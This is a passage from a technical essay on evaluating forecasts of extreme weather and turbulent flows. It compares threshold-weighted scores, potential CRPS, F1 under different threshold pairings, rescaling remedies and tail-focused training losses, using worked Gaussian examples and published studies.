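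The reversal also occurs with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a simple model that predicted growth from its own recent values had a worse CRPS than a version whose coefficients and volatility could change over time. On roughly the worst tenth of quarters, the simple model appeared better. Its CRPS for forecasts four quarters ahead was 0.87, against 0.97 for the flexible model. When inflation forecasts were tested only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter. The threshold-weighted CRPS again ranked the flexible growth model above the simple one, and on that score no model forecast high inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

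### Squared error for the tail

Many weather and flow models issue only one number per case, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to escape the dilemma for such forecasts. The usual practice is to average the squared error over only the cases in which an event occurred. Biegert and colleagues call this average the outcome-weighted squared error. The forecast with the best expected score is E[Y | Y > t], the average outcome given that an extreme occurs, so a forecaster who wants a good score should predict a value above the threshold every day.

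Taggart found a consistent alternative by looking at the people who use the forecast. Suppose each user acts when the forecast exceeds a personal level θ. A user who acts needlessly, or fails to act when it was necessary, loses an amount proportional to the distance between θ and the outcome. Adding up these losses over all possible levels gives the ordinary squared error, apart from a constant factor. Adding them up only over levels above t gives the threshold-weighted squared error. With x as the forecast, it works out as follows:

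| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hit | (x − y)² |
| Miss | (y − t)² |
| False alarm | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| Correct negative | 0 |

The score is consistent for the mean because each of these users does best by acting when the mean exceeds θ, so the mean is still a best forecast after some users are dropped. It is not strictly consistent, because when the mean is below the threshold, any other forecast below it does equally well.

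The penalties for misses and false alarms are unequal. With a threshold of 40 degrees, a forecast of 38 and an outcome of 42 is a miss with a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42 and an outcome of 38 is a false alarm with a penalty of 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 both times. Both penalties count only users with levels between 40 and 42 degrees. After the false alarm, the outcome is 2 to 4 degrees from their levels, or 3 on average. After the miss, it is 0 to 2 degrees away, or 1 on average.

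Biegert and colleagues point out this threefold difference and warn against reading it as an economic cost ratio. The difference is threefold only when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides. If the forecast is 42 degrees and the day reaches only 30, the penalty is 44.

The Gaussian forecasts from earlier sections show how much the choice between the two scores matters. Their correlation with the truth is 0.8, and the event threshold is again the 99th percentile.

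| Forecast | Squared error, all cases | Outcome-weighted | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.0040 |
| Damped | 0.36 | 1.16 | 0.0019 |
| Long-run average every day | 1.00 | 7.20 | 0.0021 |

The realistic forecast is clearly the best when only the extremes count, but it has the worst threshold-weighted score, behind a forecast that never predicts an extreme. The damped forecast has the best threshold-weighted score because it is the conditional mean, but its score is only about 9% better than that of the long-run average.

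A user who finds misses more harmful than false alarms should not rely on this score. The threefold penalty arises because the score is designed for forecasts of the mean, not because it concentrates on the tail. Taggart gives the same construction for quantiles. One version replaces forecasts and outcomes below t with t, then adds a penalty of α for each degree by which the forecast is too low and 1 − α for each degree by which it is too high. If α is 0.9, the penalty for a miss is nine times that for a false alarm that is the same size after this replacement. This suits the user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, who needs the 90th percentile, but it requires a model that forecasts that percentile.

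### Scoring the information and not the scale

Evaluators often have to compare models built for different purposes, such as one that forecasts the mean and one that forecasts a single plausible course of events. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes recalibrating both models before scoring them.

Their method uses all the pairs of forecasts and outcomes in the test set to replace each forecast value with a full distribution. It chooses the distributions that give the lowest average CRPS while ensuring that a higher forecast never leads to a lower value at any quantile. The potential CRPS is the average CRPS of these distributions. It measures how well one could forecast the outcome from the model's output after learning which outcomes tend to follow each value of that output.

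In one of their simulations, a weather state W between 0 and 10 determines the distribution of the outcome. Four models receive W as input, but each outputs a different number. Quantile loss here is the standard penalty for a forecast of the 90th percentile.

| Model's forecast | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Quantile loss at 90% | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
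| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

On each of the first three scores, the best model is the one that reports the quantity for which that score is consistent. The potential CRPS is the same for all four models, since each model's forecast is a strictly increasing function of the others. Like α(ω), it doesn't change under strictly increasing transformations of the forecast, but unlike α(ω), it needs no event threshold and changes when the outcomes are rescaled. The river model that halves every water level has a potential CRPS of zero. In a large sample, the realistic and damped Gaussian forecasts both have a potential CRPS of about 0.34, compared with 0.56 for the long-run distribution issued every day.

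Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, extend the method to the tail by scoring the recalibrated distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. They average the score over all cases, so any probability that a recalibrated forecast places above the threshold worsens its score when no event occurs. If the threshold varies from month to month, they first subtract it from both forecast and outcome, so that both are expressed relative to that month's threshold.

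Recalibrating on the test data somewhat overstates a model's skill. Gneiting and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect it to be roughly offset by the more sophisticated corrections that weather services use in practice. That argument is weaker for extremes. If the highest forecast in the test set happens to be for the same case as the highest outcome, the method replaces that forecast with certainty about the value that occurred, so the case gets a penalty of zero. One such coincidence hardly matters among thousands of ordinary cases, but it can account for much of the apparent skill in the tail when a location has only five or ten events. The method also can't show that a model is worse than the long-run distribution, even if the model's forecasts are pure noise.

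### Splitting a score into its parts

Recalibration also shows why one model scores better than another. The split of a mean score into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration, introduced in the first section, needs three averages: the score of the original forecasts, the score of the recalibrated ones, and the score of the overall mean ȳ issued every time. Then

uncertainty = score of ȳ

discrimination = score of ȳ − score of recalibrated forecasts

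miscalibration = score of original forecasts − score of recalibrated forecasts.

Biegert and colleagues recalibrate point forecasts with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function of the forecast that best fits the outcomes. This ensures that discrimination and miscalibration are both non-negative for a score that is consistent for the mean.

The split of the threshold-weighted squared error gives both Gaussian forecasts an uncertainty of 0.0021 and a discrimination of 0.0002. Miscalibration is 0 for the damped forecast and 0.0021 for the realistic one, so it explains the whole difference between their scores. Biegert and colleagues likewise trace most of the differences between weather models on this score to miscalibration.

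Here, a forecast is calibrated above the threshold if it equals the conditional mean whenever that mean is extreme, and stays at or below the threshold otherwise. In a system so unpredictable that the conditional mean never reaches the threshold, a model that never forecasts an extreme is perfectly calibrated. A physics-based model that simulates one possible course of the weather isn't designed to forecast the conditional mean, so a large miscalibration term may only reflect that it was built for a different purpose. For the outcome-weighted squared error, this term is misleading, because a model would have to predict an extreme every time to count as calibrated.

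The potential CRPS avoids the problem by scoring recalibrated forecasts, which have no miscalibration by construction, so the score equals uncertainty minus discrimination. This suits a weather service that will correct the model's output before publishing it. But a city that opens cooling centres when the raw forecast reaches 41 degrees can learn very little from the score about whether the centres will open on the right days.

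### What happens below the threshold

Suppose the event threshold is 40 degrees and two forecasts each give a 5% chance of 42 degrees. One puts the remaining 95% on 39 degrees, and the other puts it on 15. Both get the same threshold-weighted CRPS whatever temperature occurs. An evaluator who uses only this score could choose a model that is useless on ordinary days, or one that misses dangerous heat just under the threshold.

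Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises smoothly through the threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 1. In their simulation, this also widened the relative gap between the perfect and unconditional forecasters, which scored 0.053 and 0.062 respectively. Reporting the ordinary CRPS as well is a simpler precaution, since a model can do well on one score and badly on the other.

Wessel and colleagues measured this trade-off by training their wind model directly on the threshold-weighted CRPS. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the tail score improved by about 1.3% on average, while the ordinary CRPS became 3.6% worse with one type of distribution and 2.9% worse with another. They then trained on a combination,

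CRPS + γ × twCRPS.

With γ = 20 and the first type of distribution, they kept nearly all of the improvement in the tail, and the ordinary CRPS was only 1.6% worse. Training for the tail helped little when they trained on one station at a time, probably because each station had recorded too few strong winds.

Raising the threshold doesn't keep improving the score as a test of the tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) casts doubt on whether proper scores can adequately assess tail behaviour at all, and this problem grows as events become rarer.

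### Models trained on a similar score

Biegert and colleagues object that the threshold-weighted squared error favours models trained on squared error. Both scores are consistent for the mean, so training already optimises those models for the kind of forecast that the evaluation rewards. A physics-based model has no training loss, so it lacks this advantage.

Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. If users asked for the mean, a model deserves credit for learning to predict it. Gneiting and colleagues consider it better in principle to announce the scoring function in advance, and offer the potential CRPS for comparisons where doing so would put the competitors on unequal terms. But people who prepare for extremes rarely want the mean, so for them a better threshold-weighted squared error may show only that a model's training matched the score. An evaluator can check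 this by comparing the models' discrimination, which doesn't depend on how they scale their output.

### Extremes that happen together

All the scores so far evaluate forecasts of one variable at a time, but damage often depends on several. Suppose two rivers each have a 10% chance of flooding tomorrow. The chance that both flood is 10% if they always flood together, but only 1% if they flood independently. This difference matters to a town just downstream of where the rivers meet, but forecasts that differ only in this respect have the same CRPS for each river.

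*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this on simulated series with known links over time and between variables. It compares the true distribution with forecasts that remove one kind of link. The table shows each score as a multiple of the score for the true distribution, so 1.00 means that removing the link did not change the score.

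| Score | Links over time removed | Links between variables removed |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantile loss | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy score | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Censored signature-kernel score | 1.21 | 1.26 |

The energy score extends the CRPS to several variables by using distances between vectors instead of numbers. The signature-kernel score, which Chevyrev and Oberhauser proposed in 2022, compares whole paths through time. Redhead and colleagues add a censored version that focuses on the tail. It merges the paths of little interest into a single average path, much as the censored likelihood score merges all values below its threshold.

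The censored score does move in the right direction, with penalties of 0.21 and 0.26, but its standard deviation across five runs was 0.23 for the true distribution, so a single comparison could easily miss the fault. The paper also tested whether scores picked the forecasting model that led to the best decisions. A version of the new score designed for each decision picked the best model in 16 of 20 trials of currency investment and in all 20 trials of cloud-computing capacity. The CRPS never picked it in either task. Quantile loss and the version of the new score designed for unusual paths in general both picked it in every capacity trial but in no investment trial.

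Allen and colleagues extend the threshold-weighted CRPS more directly. They map every combination of values outside the region of interest to one fixed point and then apply the energy score or a similar proper score. The region can include combinations in which no single value is extreme, such as several days of moderate rain that together cause a flood. If the user already knows which combination causes the damage, it is even simpler to score that combination directly. For example, the town below the two rivers can add up their flows in each scenario of a joint forecast and apply the ordinary threshold-weighted CRPS to the total.

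## Why the measures can rank the same models differently

The four views differ first on whether to judge a model by the scale of its outputs or only by their order. The river model that always predicts half the true water level gets a perfect score on α(ω) and the potential CRPS, but not on squared error, D or F1 at matched thresholds.

Biegert and colleagues consider the order of the forecasts useful in itself, because a forecaster who remembers that similar values have often come before extreme heat can still act on them. Rudy and Sapsis point out that a measure with separate thresholds for truth and forecast treats the output only as an indicator for sorting cases, and no longer as an estimate of y.

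Scale alone can determine which forecast scores best. Gneiting and colleagues repeated their simulation of four equally informative forecasts, keeping the forecasts the same but squaring every outcome. The forecast of the 90th percentile then had the best root mean squared error, mean absolute error and quantile loss, because its values tend to be larger than those of the others. The potential CRPS was 118 for all four.

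### How the tail limits F1

F1 depends on both scale and order, and the identity from the first section separates them:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + B).

Hits can't outnumber events, so recall is at most 1. They can't outnumber warnings either, so recall is at most B. Therefore

F1 ≤ 2 × min(1, B) / (1 + B).

At matched thresholds, B is the share of forecasts above a, divided by ω. Shuffling the forecasts wouldn't change B, so the tail of the output density limits F1 however the forecasts are paired with outcomes. The maximum F1 is 1 when B = 1 and 0.67 when the model warns half as often or twice as often as events occur.

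A model's frequency bias B, the number of events it forecasts divided by the number that occur, sets a ceiling on its F1. How close the model gets to that ceiling depends on how well it ranks the cases. If B is below 1, F1 equals the ceiling times precision, and if B is above 1, it equals the ceiling times recall. Finley's frequency bias was 1.96, so his ceiling was 0.68. He correctly forecast 55% of the tornadoes, which gave him an F1 of 0.37. The three AI weather models that Biegert and colleagues tested on heat records had frequency biases between 0.37 and 0.60, so their ceilings were between 0.54 and 0.75, however well they ranked the cases.

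The precision-recall plot shows the same thing. Since recall equals B times precision, each value of B corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and F1 at matched thresholds is calculated at the one point where that line meets the model's curve. The output density sets the position of this point on a curve determined by the ranking. α(ω) averages precision over the whole curve and does not depend on that point, so a model with the higher curve can still have the lower F1.

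### A worked example

Suppose the truth has a standard normal distribution and events are the top 5% of values, so the event threshold is 1.645. Model A forecasts the conditional mean and has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, so its outputs have a standard deviation of 0.8. Model B has a correlation of 0.75 with the truth, and its outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the truth. Model C is a shuffled copy of the truth.

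The figures below are new calculations, not published test results. They assume that forecast and truth are jointly normal. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for precision and recall in this case. D for the damped forecast assumes 10,000 cases, and the zeros assume that the evaluator knows the densities exactly.

| Model | Squared error | D | α(ω) | Frequency bias | F1, matched thresholds |
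|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Model C | 2.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Model A, multiplied by 1.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Model A does best on squared error and on ranking. On D, Model B and the useless Model C tie for first, and Model A comes last. On F1, Model B beats Model A, and Model C is far behind both.

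Model A has a lower F1 than Model B because it warns too seldom. Its frequency bias is 0.40, meaning it issues 40 warnings for every 100 events, so its F1 could be at most 0.57 even if every warning were right. In fact 67% of its warnings are right, which lowers its F1 to 0.38. Model B issues as many warnings as there are events, so its F1 could be as high as 1, but it catches only 44% of events and its F1 is 0.44. Model C also issues as many warnings as there are events, but almost none of them are right, so its F1 is close to 0.

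The last row shows Model A with its outputs multiplied by 1.25 to match the variance of the truth. Rescaling leaves α(ω) unchanged, raises F1 from 0.38 to about 0.50 because the ceiling rises to 1, and makes squared error slightly worse. The rescaled Model A still beats or equals Model B on every measure in the table, so Model B's lead on F1 came entirely from its scale.

A stronger reason to call Model A the better source of information is that its forecasts have the higher correlation with the truth. When forecast and truth are jointly normal, the forecast with the higher correlation has higher precision at every level of recall. Pic and colleagues call this dominance and argue that it is the only objective way to rank precision-recall curves, since any single summary number assumes a particular kind of user. Anyone free to choose a warning threshold would therefore choose Model A. A user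 who can't adjust the threshold and has to take the forecasts at face value catches 27% of events with Model A and 44% with Model B, though a smaller share of Model B's warnings are correct.

The disagreement grows as events become rarer and Model A's frequency bias falls:

| Event rate | Frequency bias of Model A | F1 of Model A | F1 of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
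| 1% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The two models perform about equally when 20% of cases count as events. An evaluator who tested them only on fairly common events would not learn that Model B does much better when only 1% of cases count as events.

### Three ways to pair the thresholds

Much of the disagreement comes down to how the evaluator pairs the warning threshold with the event threshold. One procedure contains all the options. To draw precision-recall curves for extreme heat and cold, *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the weather model of that name, multiplied each forecast's deviation from the local median by a "gain" g and varied g. With m as the median, a rescaled forecast exceeds the event threshold exactly when the original forecast exceeds

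b = m + (a − m) / g.

Raising the gain is the same as lowering the warning threshold. A gain of 1 gives matched thresholds. For Model A, a gain of 1.25 lowers the warning threshold from 1.645 to 1.316, the 95th percentile of the model's outputs. Trying every gain traces the curve.

| Pairing | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for truth and forecast | F1 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
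| Each at its own 95th percentile | F1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Every warning threshold | α(ω) | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Of the three options, only using the same value tests the forecast as issued. But Jenkner notes in *Quantile-based categorical statistics* that a fixed threshold cuts the two distributions at an unknown point, which can leave a cell of the table empty and make some scores impossible to compute. At an event rate of 0.1%, Model A would issue an average of 0.56 warnings in 10,000 cases. More than half of test sets that size would contain no warnings, leaving precision undefined.

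In *Quantile-based short-range QPF evaluation over Switzerland*, Jenkner, Frei and Schwierz (2008) avoided this when testing rainfall forecasts by setting separate thresholds for the forecasts and the observations, both at the same quantile level. The number of warnings then equals the number of events, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. Only the number of hits can still differ between models, so other scores built from the four counts must also rank the models the same way. For example, Peirce's score becomes (recall − ω)/(1 − ω), which is 0.47 for Model A and 0.41 for Model B.

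Scores computed with own-quantile thresholds do not show the error of scale, but that error is easy to report separately. Jenkner and colleagues pair a debiased version of Peirce's score with the quantile difference. For Model A at an event rate of 5%, that difference is 0.33 standard deviations. Unlike a single F1, the two numbers together show that Model A ranks cases better than Model B and that its extremes are too small.

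A percentile threshold is an own-quantile threshold only if the percentile comes from the model's own forecasts. Collard and colleagues score each temperature forecast by its percentile in the local climate, and suggest that for a single forecast the percentile defining the event should also be a good warning threshold. But they take the percentile from the true temperatures, so this is a matched threshold on a different scale. Model A exceeds the 95th percentile of the truth on only 2% of days, whereas it would exceed its own 95th percentile on 5%. Collard and colleagues' results don't depend on the choice of warning threshold, because they measure ROC area.

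The full sweep is the least sensitive to scale at a single location, but pooling several locations can make scale matter again. Pic and colleagues imagine two stations where one forecast has a correlation of 0.85 with the truth and its rival 0.80. The first dominates at both stations. They then double the rival's variability at one station only, which doesn't change how it ranks the days there. With the gain method, the pooled curves now cross, which makes each forecast look better for some users. The same happened with real temperature forecasts at two grid points, where the European Centre's physics-based model dominated GraphCast at each point but not after pooling.

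A small example of theirs shows how pooling can mislead:

| | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings at station 1 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 8 |
| Correct warnings at station 2 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Both stations together | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

The first forecast has the higher precision at each station but the lower precision overall, because it issues most of its warnings at the station where warnings are usually wrong. Pic and colleagues prove that this reversal can't happen if the two forecasts have the same frequency bias at every station. They recommend recalibrating each forecast station by station, then pooling curve points that have the same frequency bias. This extends the own-quantile idea from one threshold to all of them.

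### When rescaling is a fair remedy

For yes-or-no warnings at one place, with a long record and stable conditions, it is harsh to mark Model A down for its lower F1, because the fault is easy to fix. Multiplying its predictions by 1.25 makes it the better model on F1. Lowering the warning threshold to 1.316 works just as well and leaves the squared error at 0.36.

Corrections learned from past data also appear to carry over to new data. Biegert and colleagues fitted their recalibration to 2018 and 2019 forecasts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the European Centre's physics-based model, then applied it to both models' 2020 forecasts. The ranking of the two models at the 1st and 99th percentiles was largely the same as with a recalibration fitted to the 2020 data itself. But the loss from using older data generally grew as the thresholds became more extreme, particularly for short-range forecasts.

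Climate scientists have argued about rescaling for decades because their estimates of local weather from large-scale patterns also vary too little. The IPCC's *Working Group I* assessment describes two remedies: inflation, which multiplies the estimates by a factor, and randomisation, which adds the missing variability as noise. Von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, rejects inflation because it assumes that large-scale conditions account for all local variability, and recommends adding noise.

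Each remedy has a drawback for Model A. When the model forecasts 2.0, the truth averages 2.0, but the inflated forecast is 2.5. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 also gives the outputs the right variance and doesn't exaggerate the predictable part, but it lowers the correlation with the truth from 0.8 to 0.64. Squared error doubles to 0.72, α(ω) falls to 0.30, and F1 falls to 0.34, which is lower than for the uncorrected forecasts. Noise is therefore a poor way to improve warnings. Von Storch's objection to inflation matters little to someone who only wants to know which days to warn about, but it matters a great deal to anyone who will use the outputs as simulated weather.

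#### Too few events

An operator who sets a warning threshold from past forecasts has to estimate a quantile far in the tail. If n past forecasts lie above the threshold, the long-run frequency of warnings will typically be off by a fraction of about 1/√n. Gneiting and colleagues obtained meaningful results for ordinary weather from about 730 cases per grid point. Only about seven of those cases lie above the 99th percentile, so the warning frequency for a threshold set there would typically be off by about 37%, or more if extremes cluster.

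Fitting one scale factor to all 730 cases is more precise. For Model A, the factor would typically be off by about 2%, which changes the number of warnings at a 1% event rate by about 14%. A single factor works only if the model damps its extremes by the same factor as its ordinary forecasts, and seven events are too few to check whether it does.

#### Changing conditions

The right factor depends on how predictable the weather is. Suppose an operator fits the factor of 1.25 when the correlation is 0.8, and the correlation then falls to 0.5 in a less predictable season. Because the model forecasts the conditional mean, the standard deviation of its forecasts also falls to 0.5. Even after rescaling, it issues only one warning for every 12 events at a 5% event rate. If the correlation rises to 0.95 instead, the same factor produces 66% more warnings than events.

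Real models can need very different factors in different places. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) examined temperature forecasts for 10 to 15 days ahead. Over most of the globe, forecasts from FuXi, a model from Fudan University, varied 25% to 75% less than the real temperatures. Restoring the variance would take a factor of 1.3 in some places and 4 in others. FuXi also lost much of its fine-scale detail between day 10 and day 11, when a separately trained part of the model takes over. Fitting a separate factor for each place and forecast range would deal with this but leave fewer cases for each fit.

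#### Outputs that feed another model

Some models run on their own outputs, forecasting tomorrow and then using that forecast to predict the day after. Suppose each day's value has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous day's. The best forecast for tomorrow is then 0.8 times today's value, and rescaling turns it into today's value unchanged. Repeating the step five times gives the following squared errors:

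| Days ahead | Original | Rescaled at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.34 |

By the fifth day, the rescaled forecast is worse than the long-run average, which has an error of 1. Rudy and Sapsis similarly warn that models trained on losses that favour extremes make larger errors on ordinary cases, and that these errors compound when the model runs forward on its own outputs. An operator can avoid the problem by running the original model to the end and rescaling only the final forecast.

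Rescaling forecasts to the right variance can still give the wrong frequency of extremes when the next model combines several of them. Suppose a flood model averages the rainfall index at ten stations. At each station, a shared weather pattern accounts for 64% of the variance, and the rest is local and independent. A model that predicts only the shared pattern forecasts the same value everywhere. Rescaling gives each station the right variance by exaggerating the shared pattern, so the ten stations now have their extremes on the same days. If the true average exceeds some level 1% of the time, the rescaled average exceeds it 2.8% of the time. Von Storch's remedy, adding independent noise at each station, would give the right frequency, so it is better here.

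## Evidence from simulated turbulent flows

The worked examples so far mostly assume that truth and forecast are jointly normal. Turbulent flows are a harder test because their extremes come in sudden bursts. A long simulation can supply many of these extremes. Rudy and Sapsis used two such flows to test whether a different training loss would improve forecasts of extremes. They could not use α* as the loss for training a neural network because it is not differentiable and small batches of data approximate it poorly.

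### Two forecasting tasks

The first task was to forecast the rate of energy dissipation in Kolmogorov flow at a Reynolds number of 40. The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, and higher values generally mean more turbulence. Dissipation surges when the velocity field briefly lines up with the force that drives the flow. The networks received the past magnitudes of three Fourier coefficients that earlier work had linked to these surges. The simulation ran for 40,000 time units, and the forecast lead times included 2, 6 and 10 units.

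The other task was to forecast the drag on a square cylinder in a flow at a Reynolds number of 5,000, where vortices break away chaotically behind it. The inputs were pressures at 40 points on the cylinder's surface, taken from a simulation lasting 20,000 time units. Current drag is easy to compute because it is almost proportional to the difference in average pressure between the front and back. Forecasting drag becomes difficult quickly as the lead time grows, and Rudy and Sapsis tried several lead times, starting from 1 time unit.

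For both tasks they used small LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which carry a running memory of past inputs. They trained on 50% of the data, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the other 40%. Each part was an unbroken stretch of time, so the test bursts were not near-copies of the training ones. For each loss and lead time, they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights. The spread in their scores shows how much the results depend on the starting weights, but not how much they would change on another stretch of the flow.

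### Four training losses

Here p is the true density of the target, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

| Loss | Penalty for one case |
|---|---|
| Squared error | (ŷ − y)² |
| Output-weighted | (ŷ − y)² / p(y) |
| Adjusted output-weighted | [1/p(y) + p(y)/p(ŷ)] × (ŷ − y)² |
| Relative entropy | e^ŷ − ŷe^y, plus 0.1 × (e^−ŷ + ŷe^−y) |

Squared error weights each true value y by its probability density p(y), so errors on extremes barely affect the average. The output-weighted loss cancels this factor, giving equal weight to equal intervals of y, however rarely the truth falls there. But the weight depends only on the true value, so a false alarm on an ordinary case adds little to the loss. The adjusted version adds a term that is large only when the forecast value is rarer than the true one.

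The relative entropy loss starts from a distribution that weights each input in proportion to the exponential of its output. Rudy and Sapsis take the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions defined by the true outputs and by the model's outputs, and simplify it to an upper bound that is easy to compute. A factor of 0.1 gives low extremes less weight, because the dangerous values in both flows are high.

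The next table gives the losses for a standard normal target. A miss is a true value of 3 with a forecast of 0, and a false alarm is a true value of 0 with a forecast of 3. Each relative entropy figure is the loss minus the loss for a perfect forecast.

| Loss | Miss | False alarm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Output-weighted | 2,031 | 23 | 90 |
| Adjusted output-weighted | 2,031 | 833 | 2.4 |
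| Relative entropy | 41 | 16 | 2.5 |

Output weighting has the same fault as any score that multiplies errors by a function of the outcome: the best forecast is no longer an honest one. For a given input x, the output that minimises the expected loss is

E[y/p(y) | x] / E[1/p(y) | x].

In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.8, this equals the conditional mean divided by 0.64, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.25, compared with 1 for the truth and 0.8 for the conditional mean. Under relative entropy, ignoring the small term for low extremes, the best output is log E[e^y | x], which in this example is the conditional mean plus 0.18. The adjusted loss has no such formula, but minimising it numerically gives about 1.35 times the conditional mean.

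The table below gives the scores of these ideal forecasts at an event rate of 5%, where μ is the conditional mean. These scores are new calculations, not results from the simulated flows.

| Loss | Best forecast | Frequency bias | α(ω) | F1, matched thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | μ | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Output-weighted | 1.56μ | 1.88 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Adjusted output-weighted | about 1.35μ | 1.26 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
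| Relative entropy | about μ + 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

All four forecasts rank the cases identically, yet the three special losses give a clearly higher F1. Changing the loss could therefore raise a network's F1 without the network learning anything more about the flow.

### Scores on the two flows

Rudy and Sapsis found much the same pattern in their trained networks.

| Measure | Kolmogorov flow | Square cylinder |
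|---|---|---|
| Density-tail error D | Adjusted loss best, except at lead time 10, where squared error is best | Adjusted loss best, then relative entropy, output-weighted and squared error |
| α(ω) | Both output-weighted losses slightly ahead for rare events at short lead times, otherwise about equal | Squared error best, except that relative entropy is slightly ahead for rare events at lead time 1 |
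| F1, matched thresholds | All three special losses beat squared error | All three special losses beat squared error |

In both flows, the networks trained on squared error produced tails that were far too thin. In Kolmogorov flow, their predicted peaks seemed to come at the right times but were too low. Output weighting produced too many very high forecasts and many false positives at all but the shortest lead times. The adjusted loss and relative entropy came closer to the true upper tail. In the cylinder flow, relative entropy gave a poor density for below-average drag, which Rudy and Sapsis attribute to the low weight they chose for that side of the distribution.

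They also measured the squared error on rare cases alone, and all three special losses again did better. This is weak evidence because of the forecaster's dilemma. In the Gaussian example, the output-weighted forecast has a squared error of 0.56 on the top 1% of cases, compared with 1.16 for the conditional mean. But it does this by exaggerating every forecast, and its error over all cases is 0.56, compared with 0.36 for the conditional mean.

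#### The odd result at lead time 10

Squared error had the best D at the longest lead time in Kolmogorov flow despite its thin tail. This can happen because D ignores the part of the tail that a network's forecasts never reach. If the true values span 8 standard deviations, a network whose forecasts cover only the lowest 5, with an average gap of 0.3 between the log densities, has a D of 0.3/5, or 0.06. A network that covers all 8 with an average gap of 0.6 has a worse D of 0.6/8, or 0.075.

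Accurate densities in the middle of the range also reduced the squared-error networks' average gap, but this may not fully explain the result. In the Gaussian example, output weighting scores better on D than squared error even when the correlation falls to 0.5 (0.19 against 0.39, with 10,000 cases). The skewed distribution of dissipation probably contributed. Another possible cause is that the networks fell well short of the ideal forecast for their loss.

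### Are prediction and quantification distinct problems?

Rudy and Sapsis conclude that predicting extreme events and quantifying them are "distinct problems". Their best evidence comes from the cylinder case, where the networks that best separated extreme from quiet cases when the warning threshold could be chosen freely were the worst at matched thresholds.

The identity F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + B) explains this. The squared-error networks issue too few warnings, which lowers their maximum possible F1, and the special losses raise that maximum by stretching or shifting the outputs. On the cylinder, the networks trained with the special losses ranked cases slightly worse on average, so their lead on F1 must have come mostly from the scale of their outputs. Lowering the warning threshold for the squared-error networks until warnings were as frequent as events would probably have given them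 the highest F1 as well.

This is only probable, because α(ω) averages precision over the whole curve, and two curves can cross near the point that matters. Rudy and Sapsis don't report the frequency bias or F1 at own-quantile thresholds, either of which would help settle the question. They published their code and simulated data, so anyone could retrain the networks and check without repeating the cylinder simulation, which takes about 43.5 hours on 128 cores.

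I think the conclusion is right, but it supports special training losses less than it seems to. For someone who only needs warnings, fitting a threshold after ordinary training is simpler, and on the cylinder it would have kept the better ranking. There is more reason to consider the adjusted loss when someone needs realistic drag values.

It is less clear why networks trained with the special losses ranked cases worse on the cylinder. One likely reason is that these losses make training depend on very few cases, and a network can easily fit the chance features of so few. With 10,000 normally distributed cases, output weighting gives about a tenth of the total weight to the roughly 13 cases more than three standard deviations above the mean.

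Rescaling the outputs cannot explain the small gains in α(ω) on Kolmogorov flow, because it does not change α(ω). The gains may instead reflect uncertainty that varies from case to case. For a normal target with unit variance, output weighting divides each conditional mean by one minus the remaining variance, so it raises uncertain forecasts the most. Suppose one case has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Training with squared error ranks the first case higher, but the second is about six times as likely to exceed the 99th percentile. Output weighting gives them forecasts of 1.33 and 2.4, so the case more likely to be extreme ranks higher.

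#### What happens when the threshold is free

If matched thresholds caused F1 and α(ω) to disagree on the cylinder, the two should agree when the warning threshold can vary. Rudy and Sapsis (2021) provide a partial test of this in *Prediction of Intermittent Fluctuations from Surface Pressure Measurements on a Turbulent Airfoil*. They chose the warning threshold that gave the best F1 on the training and validation data, then used it on the test data.

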